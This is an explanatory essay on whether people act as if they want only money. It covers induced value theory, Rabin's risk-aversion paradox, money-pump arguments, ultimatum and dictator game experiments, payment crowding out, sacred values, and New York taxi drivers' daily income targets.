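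In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) stated the rule behind this. If two options are identical except that one pays more, and choosing costs nothing, an "autonomous" individual will always choose the one that pays more. He knew that subjects may find trading tedious, enjoy winning for its own sake, or care what the others earn. His remedies were to make the rewards large compared with the effort, to pay a small commission on each trade (5 cents in two of his own market experiments), and to keep each subject's earnings private.

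By 1982 he had five conditions, which the economist P.J. Healy lists in his course slides, *ExpEcon Methods*. Besides nonsatiation, they include saliency, which means that subjects' earnings depend on what they do, in a way they understand, so a fee for turning up is not salient. Dominance requires rewards big enough to outweigh effort and anything else subjects privately gain or lose. Privacy means that subjects know only their own payments. Parallelism means that results carry over to similar circumstances outside the laboratory, and an experiment that only tests a theory in the abstract does not need it.

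If Ruth has no use for money, one token is as good to her as three. If she thinks the seller needs the money more than she does, she may buy three to help him. The market may then settle at a price other than the one predicted, and the experimenter can't tell whether the theory of markets is wrong or the payments failed to give Ruth the intended preferences. Healy notes that the first condition assumes selfish money maximisation, and asks whether experimenters should want to rule out concern for others. Ruling it out makes sense in an experiment on how prices form, but would defeat the purpose of an experiment on generosity.

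### Small bets and large ones

Bernoulli explained caution about risk by saying that each extra ducat adds less utility than the one before. Economists usually apply this to a person's total wealth and assume that nothing else about a gamble's result matters. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) showed that this explanation fails for everyday sums, because if added utility shrank fast enough to explain caution about small bets, people would be absurdly cautious about large ones.

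Suppose Ruth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so however rich or poor she was. Suppose also that an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the one before it. Call the utility of the last $100 she owns 100 points. Since she refuses the bet, the next $110 would add at most 100 points, or 10/11 of a point per dollar on average. If she had that extra $110, she would refuse the bet again. The $100 she would then be risking is worth at most 91 points, so another $110 would add at most 91. The $110 after that would add at most 83, and each further $110 would add at most 10/11 as much as the one before. Even if this went on forever, the total would be at most 1,100 points, so no gain, however large, is worth more than that to her.

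Each $100 is worth more to her as she gets poorer. The $100 beneath her last $100 is worth at least 100 points too. If she were $200 poorer, the $110 she could win would be worth at least 110 points, and she would still refuse the bet, so the $100 at risk must be worth at least 110, and the $100 beneath it at least as much. By the same reasoning, the next two hundreds are worth at least 121 points each, the two after that 133 each, and the two after that 146 each. Together, the $1,000 is worth at least 1,221 points. Since no gain is worth more than 1,100, she will refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

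Rabin's argument holds even if a millionaire would take the small bet. If someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever they own less than $350,000, and we know almost nothing about their preferences above that level, then at $340,000 they must refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

Rabin's own explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. On this account, people judge a bet by its gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. If Ruth counts each dollar lost as two, she refuses the small bet because she weighs a gain of 110 against a loss of 200. She still accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $3,000, because she weighs a gain of 3,000 against a loss of 2,000.

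In *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (2020), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues tested on 77 students in Rotterdam whether people care only about their final wealth. Offered a roughly even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11, 88% refused. The researchers then presented one gamble in two ways that led to the same final sums. In one version, students received some money and could bet €10 of it. In the other, they chose between €10 for certain and a chance of €21, so they could not lose money. In the first version 78% turned down the gamble, and in the second 62% did. If only final wealth mattered, the shares should have been the same.

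The researchers also measured the students' utility for sums of this size, found no curvature, and conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of the paradox. The gap between 78% and 62% modestly supports that conclusion (p = 0.04), but most students still chose the safe option when no loss was apparent. Bleichrodt and colleagues had expected these safe choices because people tend to give too little weight to a moderate chance of winning.

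People might also refuse small bets because they suspect a trick. Several commenters on the forum post *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* say that anyone who offers them favourable odds probably knows something about the coin. Suspicion is a good reason to refuse a bet from a stranger in the street, but it is a less plausible reason in Rotterdam, where two ten-sided dice settled the bets.

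None of this refutes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which don't specify what the outcomes are. The economist Ariel Rubinstein argued in 2006 that the outcomes could just as well be gains and losses. A theory that defines them this way can fit Ruth's refusals, but it also implies that she may choose differently when someone describes the same final sums in another way. Most theorists regard that as irrational.

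Rabin's result also undermines a precaution that some experimenters take. To infer how likely a subject thinks an event is, they need to know how much more the subject values $10 than $5. The subject might not value $10 exactly twice as much, so they offer a 10% or a 5% chance of $100 instead. Anyone who maximises expected utility values the 10% chance exactly twice as much as the 5% chance. But such a person would value $10 almost exactly twice as much as $5 anyway. Subjects who are noticeably cautious about sums this small are not maximising expected utility, so there is little reason to think the precaution works on them.

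### Strict priorities

Economists who measure willingness to pay assume that everything a person values has a price. In the earlier example, Ruth had no price for rest because she ranked her options by rest and used money only to break ties. Economists call such a ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters match. No utility function can represent it, because each length of rest would need its own range of numbers, and there are too many possible lengths to give each a separate range.

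This holds only if rest can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. If Ruth counts only whole minutes, an analyst can reuse the formula for her sabbath and score each offer by its minutes of rest plus m/(1 + m) for m dollars. Her behaviour would still be strange, because she would give up everything she owned for one more minute of rest. Few people put an ordinary good first in this way, though many may do so for something that is either kept or broken, such as a sabbath.

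A miser who always takes the larger sum, and considers rest only when the sums are equal, also has no utility function if money is finely divisible.

An observer would probably not notice any of this from a list of purchases. A shopper who always prefers more rice, and considers beans only when the amount of rice is equal, will spend everything on rice whatever the prices. Her purchases satisfy GARP, and a utility function that counts only bags of rice fits them all. But that function wrongly predicts that she doesn't care whether someone also gives her beans.

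### The money pump

The best-known argument that preferences should be consistent also seems to assume that people want money. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a version set in 1955. A dean has offered a new recruit a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The recruit prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the extra $500 doesn't make up for the lower prestige. For the same reason, the recruit prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the recruit prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige.

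The dean hints that $20 would secure a swap from full professor to assistant, and the recruit pays. The recruit pays another $20 to move from assistant to associate, and a third $20 to move from associate back to full. The recruit now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. The recruit preferred each new post to the one before, so the circular preferences seem to be at fault.

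The writer Kaj Sotala objected to arguments of this kind in a comment on *Against utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that framing them in terms of money tacitly assumes that people want to maximise money and care about nothing else. Someone who doesn't care about the $60 has lost nothing that matters to them. Sotala himself raised the obvious reply that the exploiter can trade in any resource, as long as the victim ends up with less than they started with. But he still thought that calling the result a loss required some view about what the person should be aiming for, and people in general, unlike a betting office, don't have one clear aim.

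Gustafsson defines the loss by what the victim cares about, so he doesn't need an outside view of it. He calls an option "soured" if it is the same as before except that it is worse in some way the person cares about. His argument assumes that if you prefer one thing to another, you prefer it by some margin, so you would still choose it after a small enough souring. If Ruth doesn't care about money, the exploiter can take minutes of her lunch break instead.

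Another objection is that a sensible person would foresee the trick. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the usual victim treats every trade as the last one. Gustafsson agrees that foresight would protect a recruit from the dean's scheme. A recruit who knows the whole plan foresees that the third swap would end with them paying for the full professorship. They prefer the assistant post to that outcome, so they stop after the first swap.

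His answer is a pump that asks for payment at the start. Suppose Ruth has the morning shift. She prefers mornings to afternoons, afternoons to nights, and nights to mornings. Her supervisor tells her in advance that he will make up to three offers, and that accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. She can keep the morning shift by giving up ten minutes of her lunch break.
2. If she refuses, she can swap mornings for afternoons.
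3. If she refuses again, she can swap mornings for nights.

Ruth reasons backwards from the third offer. She would accept it, because she prefers nights to mornings. The second offer is therefore a choice between afternoons and nights, and she would take afternoons. That makes the first offer a choice between afternoons and mornings with a shorter break. If she would give up more than ten minutes of break to work mornings instead of afternoons, she accepts the first offer and loses the ten minutes. She could have kept the morning shift and her full break by refusing all three offers.

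A critic can still reject some of the argument's premises. One is that at each offer Ruth considers only what can still happen. If she could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to it, she would lose nothing, but at the last step she would have to turn down nights even though she preferred them. Gustafsson argues that this solution has problems of its own.

Ruth might also say that she likes mornings less than afternoons if she gave up part of her break for them needlessly, and that such mornings differ from other mornings with a shorter break. This adds details to the outcomes, just as one could add details to the apple and the banana until no choice comes up twice. Gustafsson accepts a distinction between two outcomes only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it isn't rational here.

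Gustafsson extends the method to choices involving chance. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, but would rather have "tea if heads, nothing if tails" than "coffee if heads, nothing if tails", which violates the independence axiom. They hold the tea gamble and can give up a biscuit to lock it in. If they don't, and the coin lands heads, someone will offer them coffee instead, and they will accept. Not locking it in would therefore leave them with the coffee gamble, which they like less, so they give up the biscuit to keep a gamble they already had. Gustafsson also builds a longer pump against the choices people make in Allais's experiments. For continuity, the axiom that strict priorities violate, he finds only something that is almost a money-pump argument.

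These arguments are about what it is rational to prefer. They do not predict that people's preferences will be consistent, and they do not apply to someone whose preferences change. In the discussion of Sotala's objection, another commenter describes a robot car whose goal is to drive as many miles as possible. It takes on fuel when its tank is empty and refuses it when the tank is full, without contradiction. The same commenter thinks it would look bad if someone kept paying to swap an apple for an orange and back without eating either.

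In Gustafsson's money pumps, the victim's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. Suppose Ruth pays $20 to move from the morning shift to the night shift when her daughter's school hours change, and another $20 to move back when they change again. She is $40 poorer and back on her original shift, even though her preferences were never cyclic.

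## Experiments: people who give money away or refuse it

Under induced value theory, experimenters pay subjects to make them act as if they wanted only money. Other experimenters test whether people act that way on their own by offering them money that they can give away or refuse.

### Refusing an unfair offer

In an ultimatum game, two strangers have a sum of money to divide. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible.

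Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first experiment with the ultimatum game in 1982. Falk summarises the results in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*. German subjects divided 4 or 10 marks. Seven of the 21 proposers offered half, and the average offer was 37%. When the subjects played again a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered half, and five of the 21 responders turned down the money.

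Later experiments gave similar results. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tabulated 875 offers from seven countries. About 71% of the offers were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. A generous offer is weak evidence of generosity, because the proposer may only fear rejection. A rejection is better evidence that someone wants something other than money, because the responder could have had the money by accepting.

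Most of these subjects lived in industrial countries, and many were students. Joseph Henrich and colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and reported the results in 2001 in *In Search of Homo Economicus*. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders rejected only one offer, although most offers were low. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more and relied more on working together. A utility function that includes fairness therefore can't assume that everyone has the same idea of what is fair.

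A responder who refuses 2 marks gives up little money to show annoyance, so several researchers raised the stakes. In Lisa Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Indonesian subjects divided sums of up to three times what the average participant spent in a month. As the stakes rose, responders became more willing to accept a given share, but proposers hardly changed the share they offered.

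Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in eight villages in Meghalaya in north-east India. Their largest sum was about a year's income, a thousand times their smallest. Proposers seldom make low offers unprompted, so the researchers designed the game to encourage them. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), an online summary of the paper, responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when the sum was about a month's income, but only one in 24 when it was a year's income. Andersen and colleagues also gave villagers different amounts of money at random beforehand, which made no significant difference.

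So people who refuse money in this game still want it. They will give up some money to reject an unfair split, but few will give up a large part of a year's income.

### A utility function with envy in it

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a utility function in 1999 for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If a person receives x dollars and the other player receives y, the person's utility is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

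The envy weight α is the utility lost for each dollar by which the person is behind, and β is the utility lost for each dollar by which they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is less than 1, since someone with a β of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce their lead.

Suppose Ruth has an envy weight of 0.5, and a stranger with $10 to divide offers her $2. If she accepts, she is $6 behind the stranger, so her utility is 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If she refuses, both get nothing and her utility is 0, so she prefers to give up the $2. An offer of $2.50 would leave her indifferent, because 2.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. In general, a responder with envy weight α refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is always below a half, so nobody with this utility function refuses an even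 split.

The proposer's β determines whether he shares willingly. Giving Ruth one more dollar costs him a dollar but narrows his lead by two, and the narrower lead is worth 2β to him. If β is more than 0.5, he offers half even if he is sure she would accept less. If β is below 0.5, he offers only as much as he thinks he must to get her to accept.

The same function can explain why people look selfish in markets. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran a game in four countries in which nine proposers competed for one responder, who could accept only the best offer. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost all the money. Fehr and Schmidt show that their function predicts this result whatever the players' values of α and β. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it by offering less, because another proposer will win, so he may as well try to get what is left. Hard bargaining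 in a market is therefore poor evidence that the traders care only about money. Fehr and Schmidt expect fairness to matter more in labour markets, because a worker who feels underpaid can work less hard.

The function fits the results from Meghalaya less well. If every sum in Ruth's example rises a thousandfold, her utility from accepting is −1,000 instead of −1, and she should still refuse. A utility function fits the villagers' behaviour only if envy grows more slowly than the sums. Suppose the loss from being behind is 1.5 times the square root of the gap. Ruth then refuses $2 out of $10, because 2 − 1.5 × √6 ≈ −1.7, but accepts $2,000 out of $10,000, because 2,000 − 1.5 × √6,000 ≈ 1,884. The Meghalaya results are therefore evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's linear function, which they chose for simplicity, but not against utility functions in general.

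Ruth may also have refused because she thought the stranger was treating her badly. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 model, people want to help those who mean to help them and hurt those who mean to hurt them. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but left them out because including them would make the theory much harder to apply. If Rabin is right, Ruth might refuse $2 from a stranger who could have offered $5, but accept $2 from one who could not have offered anything else. Her choices would seem inconsistent to an analyst who recorded only the dollar amounts.

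### Giving at different prices

Researchers can rule out fear of rejection by taking away the responder's power to refuse. In this version, the dictator game, one person decides how much to give. Robert Forsythe and colleagues found in 1994 that people gave away about 22% of $5 and 23% of $10. But a single division can't show whether someone's choices are consistent, since any amount they give could be the one they prefer.

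Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving. Their subjects were 176 volunteers from university economics courses. Each subject decided eight times how to divide a set of tokens with an anonymous stranger (eleven times in one session of 34 people). Each set had between 40 and 100 tokens. A token was worth between 1 and 4 points, and its value often depended on whether the subject kept it or gave it away. Each point was worth 10 cents. At the end, the researchers picked one of each subject's decisions at random and paid both people accordingly.

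In one decision, subjects had 60 tokens worth 2 points each if kept and 1 if passed. In another, the values were reversed. Suppose a subject passed 50 tokens in the first decision and 10 in the second. They earned $2 and gave $5 in the first, and earned $5 and gave $2 in the second. But in each decision, they could have had the other decision's result for 45 tokens, with 15 left over. These choices contradict each other in the same way as Ruth's two shopping trips, with money for oneself and money for a stranger in place of rice and beans. The subject's efficiency index would be 45/60, or 0.75.

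Few real subjects did anything like this. Eighteen of the 176 failed GARP, and for 14 of those, a tiny change in one decision would have removed the contradiction. Only three had an index below 0.95. When a token was worth the same to both people, subjects gave away 23% on average, about as much as Forsythe's subjects had. In the session with eleven decisions, they gave away 37% of their tokens when a token was worth four times as much to the stranger, and 8.5% when it was worth four times as much to themselves.

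For 76 subjects, Andreoni and Miller could write down an exact utility function. They assigned each of the others to whichever of the same three functions came closest:

| What the subject did | Utility function | Exact fit | Nearest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept every token | own money | 40 | 43 |
| Gave both people the same amount | the smaller of the two amounts | 25 | 28.5 |
| Gave each token to whoever would earn more from it | the sum of the two amounts | 11 | 28.5 |

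(The halves come from one subject who was equally close to two functions.)

Only 40 subjects, or 23%, maximised their own money every time. Always taking the most money is consistent, so these 40 pass GARP, and the three subjects with a low index must be among the other 136. The remaining 133 did not always maximise their own money, but their choices exactly or nearly maximised some utility function. An economist would have made wrong predictions about most of them by assuming that they wanted only money, but not by assuming that they had a stable ranking of payments to themselves and to strangers.

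To check whether the test was too easy to pass, Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random. Over the eight decisions, 78% of the simulated people failed GARP, compared with about 10% of the real subjects. Over eleven decisions, 95% of the simulated people failed. But random choices can still score high on the efficiency index when there are only a few decisions. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, calculated that random choices over eight randomly drawn budgets have an average index of 0.91.

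Fisman and his co-authors set a harder test. Each of 76 Berkeley undergraduates saw 50 budgets, drawn as lines on a graph, and clicked on the division they wanted in each one. All 25,000 simulated random choosers failed GARP, with an average index of 0.60. Only eight students passed exactly, and all eight kept all the money. With 50 decisions, one slip of the mouse can be enough to fail. But 54 students had an index above 0.90, and 41 of those were above 0.95, while only 12 of the simulated choosers were above 0.90.

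Twenty of the students, or 26%, were perfectly selfish, close to Andreoni and Miller's 23%. The researchers fitted a utility function to each of 45 others who were consistent enough and gave something away:

U = (a × own<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − a) × other<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

Here a is the weight on the student's own money. If ρ is close to 1, the student cares about the total and gives more when giving costs less. If ρ is very negative, the student tries to keep the two amounts in a fixed proportion. If ρ is 0, the student spends the same share of the budget on the other person whatever the price of giving. Of the 45 students, 22 had a ρ between 0.1 and 0.9, so they leaned towards raising the total. Another 14 had moderately negative values, so they leaned towards reducing the gap between the two amounts. The journal version, *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), added divisions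 among three people to separate how much someone gives up for others from how they divide money between others.

### Envy without an insult

In their last session, Andreoni and Miller also tested whether people would destroy money to avoid having less than someone else. They fixed how many tokens each person got, and 34 subjects chose what a token was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. In the most unequal case, the subject got 10 tokens and the stranger got 130. At 10 cents a token, the subject earned $1 and the stranger earned $13. Choosing 5 cents halved both amounts and reduced the gap from $12 to $6.

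Eight subjects chose less than 10 cents at least once, mostly when they were behind. But 88% of all choices were for the full 10 cents, and only one subject ever chose zero. Fehr and Schmidt's function implies that many more should have chosen zero. If Ruth has an envy weight of 0.5, her utility from taking $1 while the stranger gets $13 is 1 − 0.5 × 12 = −5, so she would choose zero. Anyone with an envy weight above 1/12 should do the same, while refusing $2 out of $10 requires a weight above 1/3.

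The comparison is only suggestive because the people and the games were different. But the researchers set the numbers of tokens in Andreoni and Miller's experiment, so nobody had offered the subject a bad deal. The rarity of zeros fits Rabin's view that responders in ultimatum games are often punishing an insult. If he is right, a function that ranks only pairs of payments will predict giving fairly well and refusals less well.

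The forum post *Conceptual problems with utility functions* uses the ultimatum game to argue against utility functions in general. It argues that players who value fairness are not playing the game that the theorist solved, and doubts that a "true" ultimatum game exists. A commenter replies that fairness can simply be included in the utility function. Andreoni and Miller did something like this, estimating utility functions from one set of choices and testing them on other games. In an earlier experiment of theirs, people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma 200 times with changing partners cooperated 20% of the time. The estimated functions imply a rate between 6% and 22%, depending on how indifferent people choose. The functions were less accurate for the final rounds of games in which people contribute to a shared fund, where experienced players gave less than predicted.

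### When payment backfires

In the experiments described so far, subjects could keep, give or refuse money. Offering money can also change how people see an act, as when Ruth's sick friend insists on paying her for a favour.

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss made the best-known claim of this kind in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He compared blood donation in Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where some were paid. He argued that payment discourages people who give out of altruism, which economists call crowding out, and attracts people with a reason to hide an illness. His comparison couldn't establish that payment caused these effects, because he had no experiment that offered money to some people and not to other, similar people.

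In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for being more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups then roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the four centres that never had a fine.

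Suppose a parent came on time when being late was free, and came late when it cost 10 shekels. If the analyst describes her options only by minutes and money, she prefers being on time to being late for free, and prefers being late for 10 shekels to being on time. But if she wants money at all, she also prefers being late for free to being late for 10 shekels, so her preferences are circular. They are not circular if keeping a teacher waiting as a favour is a different act from buying extra time. Nor are they circular if parents had feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their place, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Under this second explanation, which Gneezy and Rustichini took seriously, the parents' preferences never changed. Both explanations fit the fact that parents kept coming late after the fine was removed.

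In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the same two economists varied the size of a payment. They gave 160 students a fixed fee for coming and 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who got no extra money averaged about 28 correct answers. Those who got a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23, and those who got 1 or 3 shekels averaged between 34 and 35. In a second experiment, pairs of schoolchildren collected donations for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs on a 1% commission collected 154, and pairs on a 10% commission collected 219. The researchers, not the charity, paid the commissions.

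Larger payments raised the students' scores, so indifference to money cannot explain the results. But scores were lower with a very small payment than with none. A utility function can represent this with a drop between zero and the smallest payment, after which more money helps as usual. An analyst who had observed only paid students would miss the drop and wrongly expect unpaid students to score lowest.

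Trials with blood donors have given Titmuss only limited support. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) asked 262 Swedish students to take a health examination so that they could become donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% agreed when offered about $7, and 53% agreed when they could give the $7 to a charity. Payment made no significant difference among men. The study measured willingness to become a donor, not actual donations, and the result for women rests on fairly small groups.

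In *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), a study of real donations conducted with the American Red Cross, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim report that people who heard about a gift card of $5, $10 or $15 were more likely to give blood, and that larger cards worked better. Some of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to another blood drive nearby, so the total supply rose by less than attendance did. In a 2013 review of field evidence, the same economists found that nearly all of the 19 kinds of reward they examined had raised donations, mostly without any sign that the blood was less safe. Claudia Niza and colleagues pooled a smaller set of trials that year and found no significant effect of payment in either direction.

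The studies may disagree partly because they offered different rewards to different people. People may see a gift card as a thank-you but cash as a wage. Many of the Red Cross donors had given blood before, whereas the Swedish students had not. The evidence is strong enough to reject the claim that rewards generally reduce blood donation, but not to rule out that cash puts off some people in some settings.

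### Offers that make a sacred value worse

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, studied people who said they would never trade certain things. They surveyed about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each person read about a hypothetical peace deal that required their side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. The researchers counted the thing as sacred to anyone who said giving it up could never be right, whatever the benefits. Just under half of the settlers viewed the land this way.

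One group read about a concession their own side would make. A second group read about the same concession with a material benefit added, such as $1 billion a year in American aid to Israel for a century. A third read that the other side would also give up something it held sacred. Among people for whom the concession involved a sacred value, the added benefit increased anger and support for violence. The other side's sacrifice reduced both, although it brought no material gain.

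The settlers' reaction differs from the strict priority that Ruth gave to her sabbath. If a settler ranked the land above everything else and then preferred more money to less, the aid would make a bad deal slightly better, or at least no worse. These settlers reacted as if it made the deal worse, so the offer of money for the land must itself have been part of what they objected to. They did not refuse every exchange on principle, since a painful concession from the other side made the deal less offensive. An analyst who tried to win their agreement with money would be offering the wrong thing, and offering more could do harm.

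The study measured anger and attitudes rather than choices, since nobody in it had to accept or reject a real deal. Someone who wants a better offer may also have a reason to sound unwilling to compromise. But bargaining doesn't easily explain why a larger offer would make people angrier than a smaller one.

### Volunteers, small sums and an audience

Most subjects in the laboratory games divided sums that would buy a meal. Those in Andreoni and Miller's main sessions earned an average of $9.60. At these stakes, generosity costs little, and the money comes from the experimenter rather than the subject's wages. Andersen and colleagues could afford to offer stakes as large as a year's income only by working in poor villages. The online summary of their paper includes doubts about the ethics of this, since the researchers nudged proposers into offers that could leave both people with nothing.

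The subjects also know that a researcher is watching. In a double-blind dictator game, the experimenter cannot tell who gave what. Andreoni and Miller cite two such experiments, in which people gave averages of 9% and 15%, well below the usual 23%. Some of the giving in ordinary dictator games may therefore be an attempt to look decent. The options on offer can have a similar effect, because people who are invited to give may feel that they are expected to. John List found in 2007 that many fewer dictators gave anything when they could also take money from the other person.

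Someone who always gives up the same amount of money for a good reputation can pass GARP, but a utility function fitted to their choices will predict too much giving if the next choice is private.

Recruitment is a harder problem for the money objection, because nearly all these experimenters attracted participants by offering to pay them. Participants gave less when giving cost them more, which shows that they wanted the money to some extent, even though they gave some away. Someone with no use for another $10 would have had little reason to come, so laboratory games can't show how common such people are.

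## Work records and surveys: how much money people seek

People who aren't tempted by a laboratory's payments may still have a job or answer a survey. Work records show how much free time people give up for money, and surveys record how much money they say they want.

In the standard model of work, as Crawford (2015) describes it in *Reference-dependence and loss aversion II*, people trade some of their leisure for income at a rate set by the wage. Their utility rises with both money and free time. They stop working when another hour off is worth more to them than the pay, so going home at five o'clock is consistent with the model.

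In this model, higher pay gives workers a reason to work longer, because each hour off costs them more in lost earnings, but it also makes them richer, so they can afford more time off. If the higher pay lasts only a day, it barely changes their lifetime wealth, so the model predicts longer hours on days when pay is unusually good.

### Taxi drivers with a daily target

New York taxi drivers are a convenient test because many can choose when to stop working. A typical driver leases a cab for a 12-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, and keeps the fares. Economists summarise the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage by which hours worked change when hourly earnings rise by 1%. The standard model predicts a positive elasticity for a single good day.

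In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997) found that drivers worked fewer hours when they earned more an hour, a statistically significant effect in two of three samples. Inexperienced drivers had an average elasticity of about −1, so they drove about 1% less when they earned 1% more an hour. The researchers suggested that drivers aim to earn a certain amount each day and go home when they reach it.

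The economist Henry Farber disputes this explanation, but Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, sets out a utility function that would produce such behaviour. If a driver earns Y dollars in h hours and has a target of T dollars, then

U = (1 + α)(Y − T) − C(h) if Y is below T, and

U = (1 − α)(Y − T) − C(h) if Y is at or above T.

C(h) is the disutility of effort. The target T is a reference point, and α determines how much more a dollar matters below T than above it.

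Suppose Omar drives a taxi and expects to earn $30 an hour for eight hours, so his target is $240. Let α be 1/3, so that each dollar adds 4/3 to his utility below the target and 2/3 above it. Let C(h) be 1.875h², so that after h hours, further work lowers his utility by 3.75h per hour. On a day when he earns $36 an hour, he reaches $240 after 6 hours and 40 minutes. At that point, further work lowers his utility by 25 per hour. His earnings added 48 per hour just before he reached the target, but would add only 24 per hour after it, so he goes home.

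| Earnings per hour | Hours with no target (α = 0) | Hours with the target | Day's earnings with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22.50 | 6 | 8 | $180 |
| $27 | 7.2 | 8.9 | $240 |
| $30 | 8 | 8 | $240 |
| $36 | 9.6 | 6.7 | $240 |
| $45 | 12 | 8 | $360 |

When Omar earns between about $26 and $37 an hour, he always stops at exactly $240, so the elasticity of his hours with respect to his hourly pay is −1. He stops before reaching $240 if pay is lower than that range, and keeps driving after he reaches it if pay is higher.

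The driver's target costs him money. If he earns $27 an hour one day and $36 an hour the next, he works a total of 15.6 hours and makes $480. He would make $490 if he split the same hours equally between the two days. But he still wants money, since he drives for almost nine hours on the $27 day to reach his target.

### Doubts about the target

The three samples in the 1997 study were small. Farber lists them as 70 shifts by 13 drivers, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers. Errors in recorded hours could also produce a negative elasticity by themselves. If Omar earns $240 in eight hours but his trip sheet shows ten, he seems to have worked an unusually long day at $24 an hour instead of $30. To address this, Camerer and his co-authors used other drivers' earnings on the same day to estimate what each driver could have earned. The elasticities in the two larger samples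 then became more negative, between −0.93 and −1.31.

This correction doesn't remove everything that affects a whole day. If an ice storm sends many drivers home early, those who stay may find passengers more easily. Hours will then be short and earnings high that day, even if no driver has a target.

In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber looked instead at whether drivers stopped after each trip. He argued that one day's earnings hardly change anyone's wealth, so the hours already driven should matter much more than the money already earned. His data covered 584 shifts by 21 drivers. Drivers who had earned more were more likely to stop, but the link was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for other circumstances and for differences between drivers.

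He then tried to estimate the targets themselves. *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008) concluded that drivers may have a target on a given day, but that it varies a great deal from day to day and most shifts end before the driver reaches it. A driver's average target is therefore little help in predicting when the driver will stop.

Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed Farber's data and argued that drivers' targets vary because their expectations do. Following a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, they assumed that drivers aim for what they expect to earn, which is more on a busy Friday than on a quiet Monday. They estimated each driver's target from his earlier shifts on the same day of the week. They also assumed that drivers have a target for hours, so that working longer than expected feels like a loss,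 just as earning less than expected does.

They divided the shifts by whether the driver had earned more or less than expected in the first hour. After a good first hour, a driver is likely to reach his income target before his hours target, and after a bad one the reverse is likely. In the standard model, an unexpectedly good or bad first hour should have little effect on what makes him stop later.

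After a good start, each extra hour of work raised the chance that a driver stopped after a trip by 2.8 percentage points, and earnings had no significant effect. After a bad start, each extra $100 earned raised the chance by 3.7 points, and hours had no significant effect. Crawford and Meng infer that drivers usually stop around the second target they reach. But the estimated effect of earnings was almost the same after a good start, at 3.5 points per $100, though less precise. The evidence that drivers behave differently on good and bad days therefore comes mainly from the effect of hours.

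### Every taxi in New York

Farber obtained electronic meter records of every taxi trip in the city from 2009 to 2013 and analysed about 5 million shifts by 8,802 randomly chosen drivers. Comparing each driver's hours with his own hourly earnings gave an elasticity of −0.10. When Farber used the earnings of other drivers on the same day to correct for errors, the elasticity rose to 0.59, meaning that drivers worked about 6% longer when pay was 10% higher. The elasticity was higher on night shifts (0.63) than on day shifts (0.37), perhaps because a day driver has to hand the cab over to the night driver.

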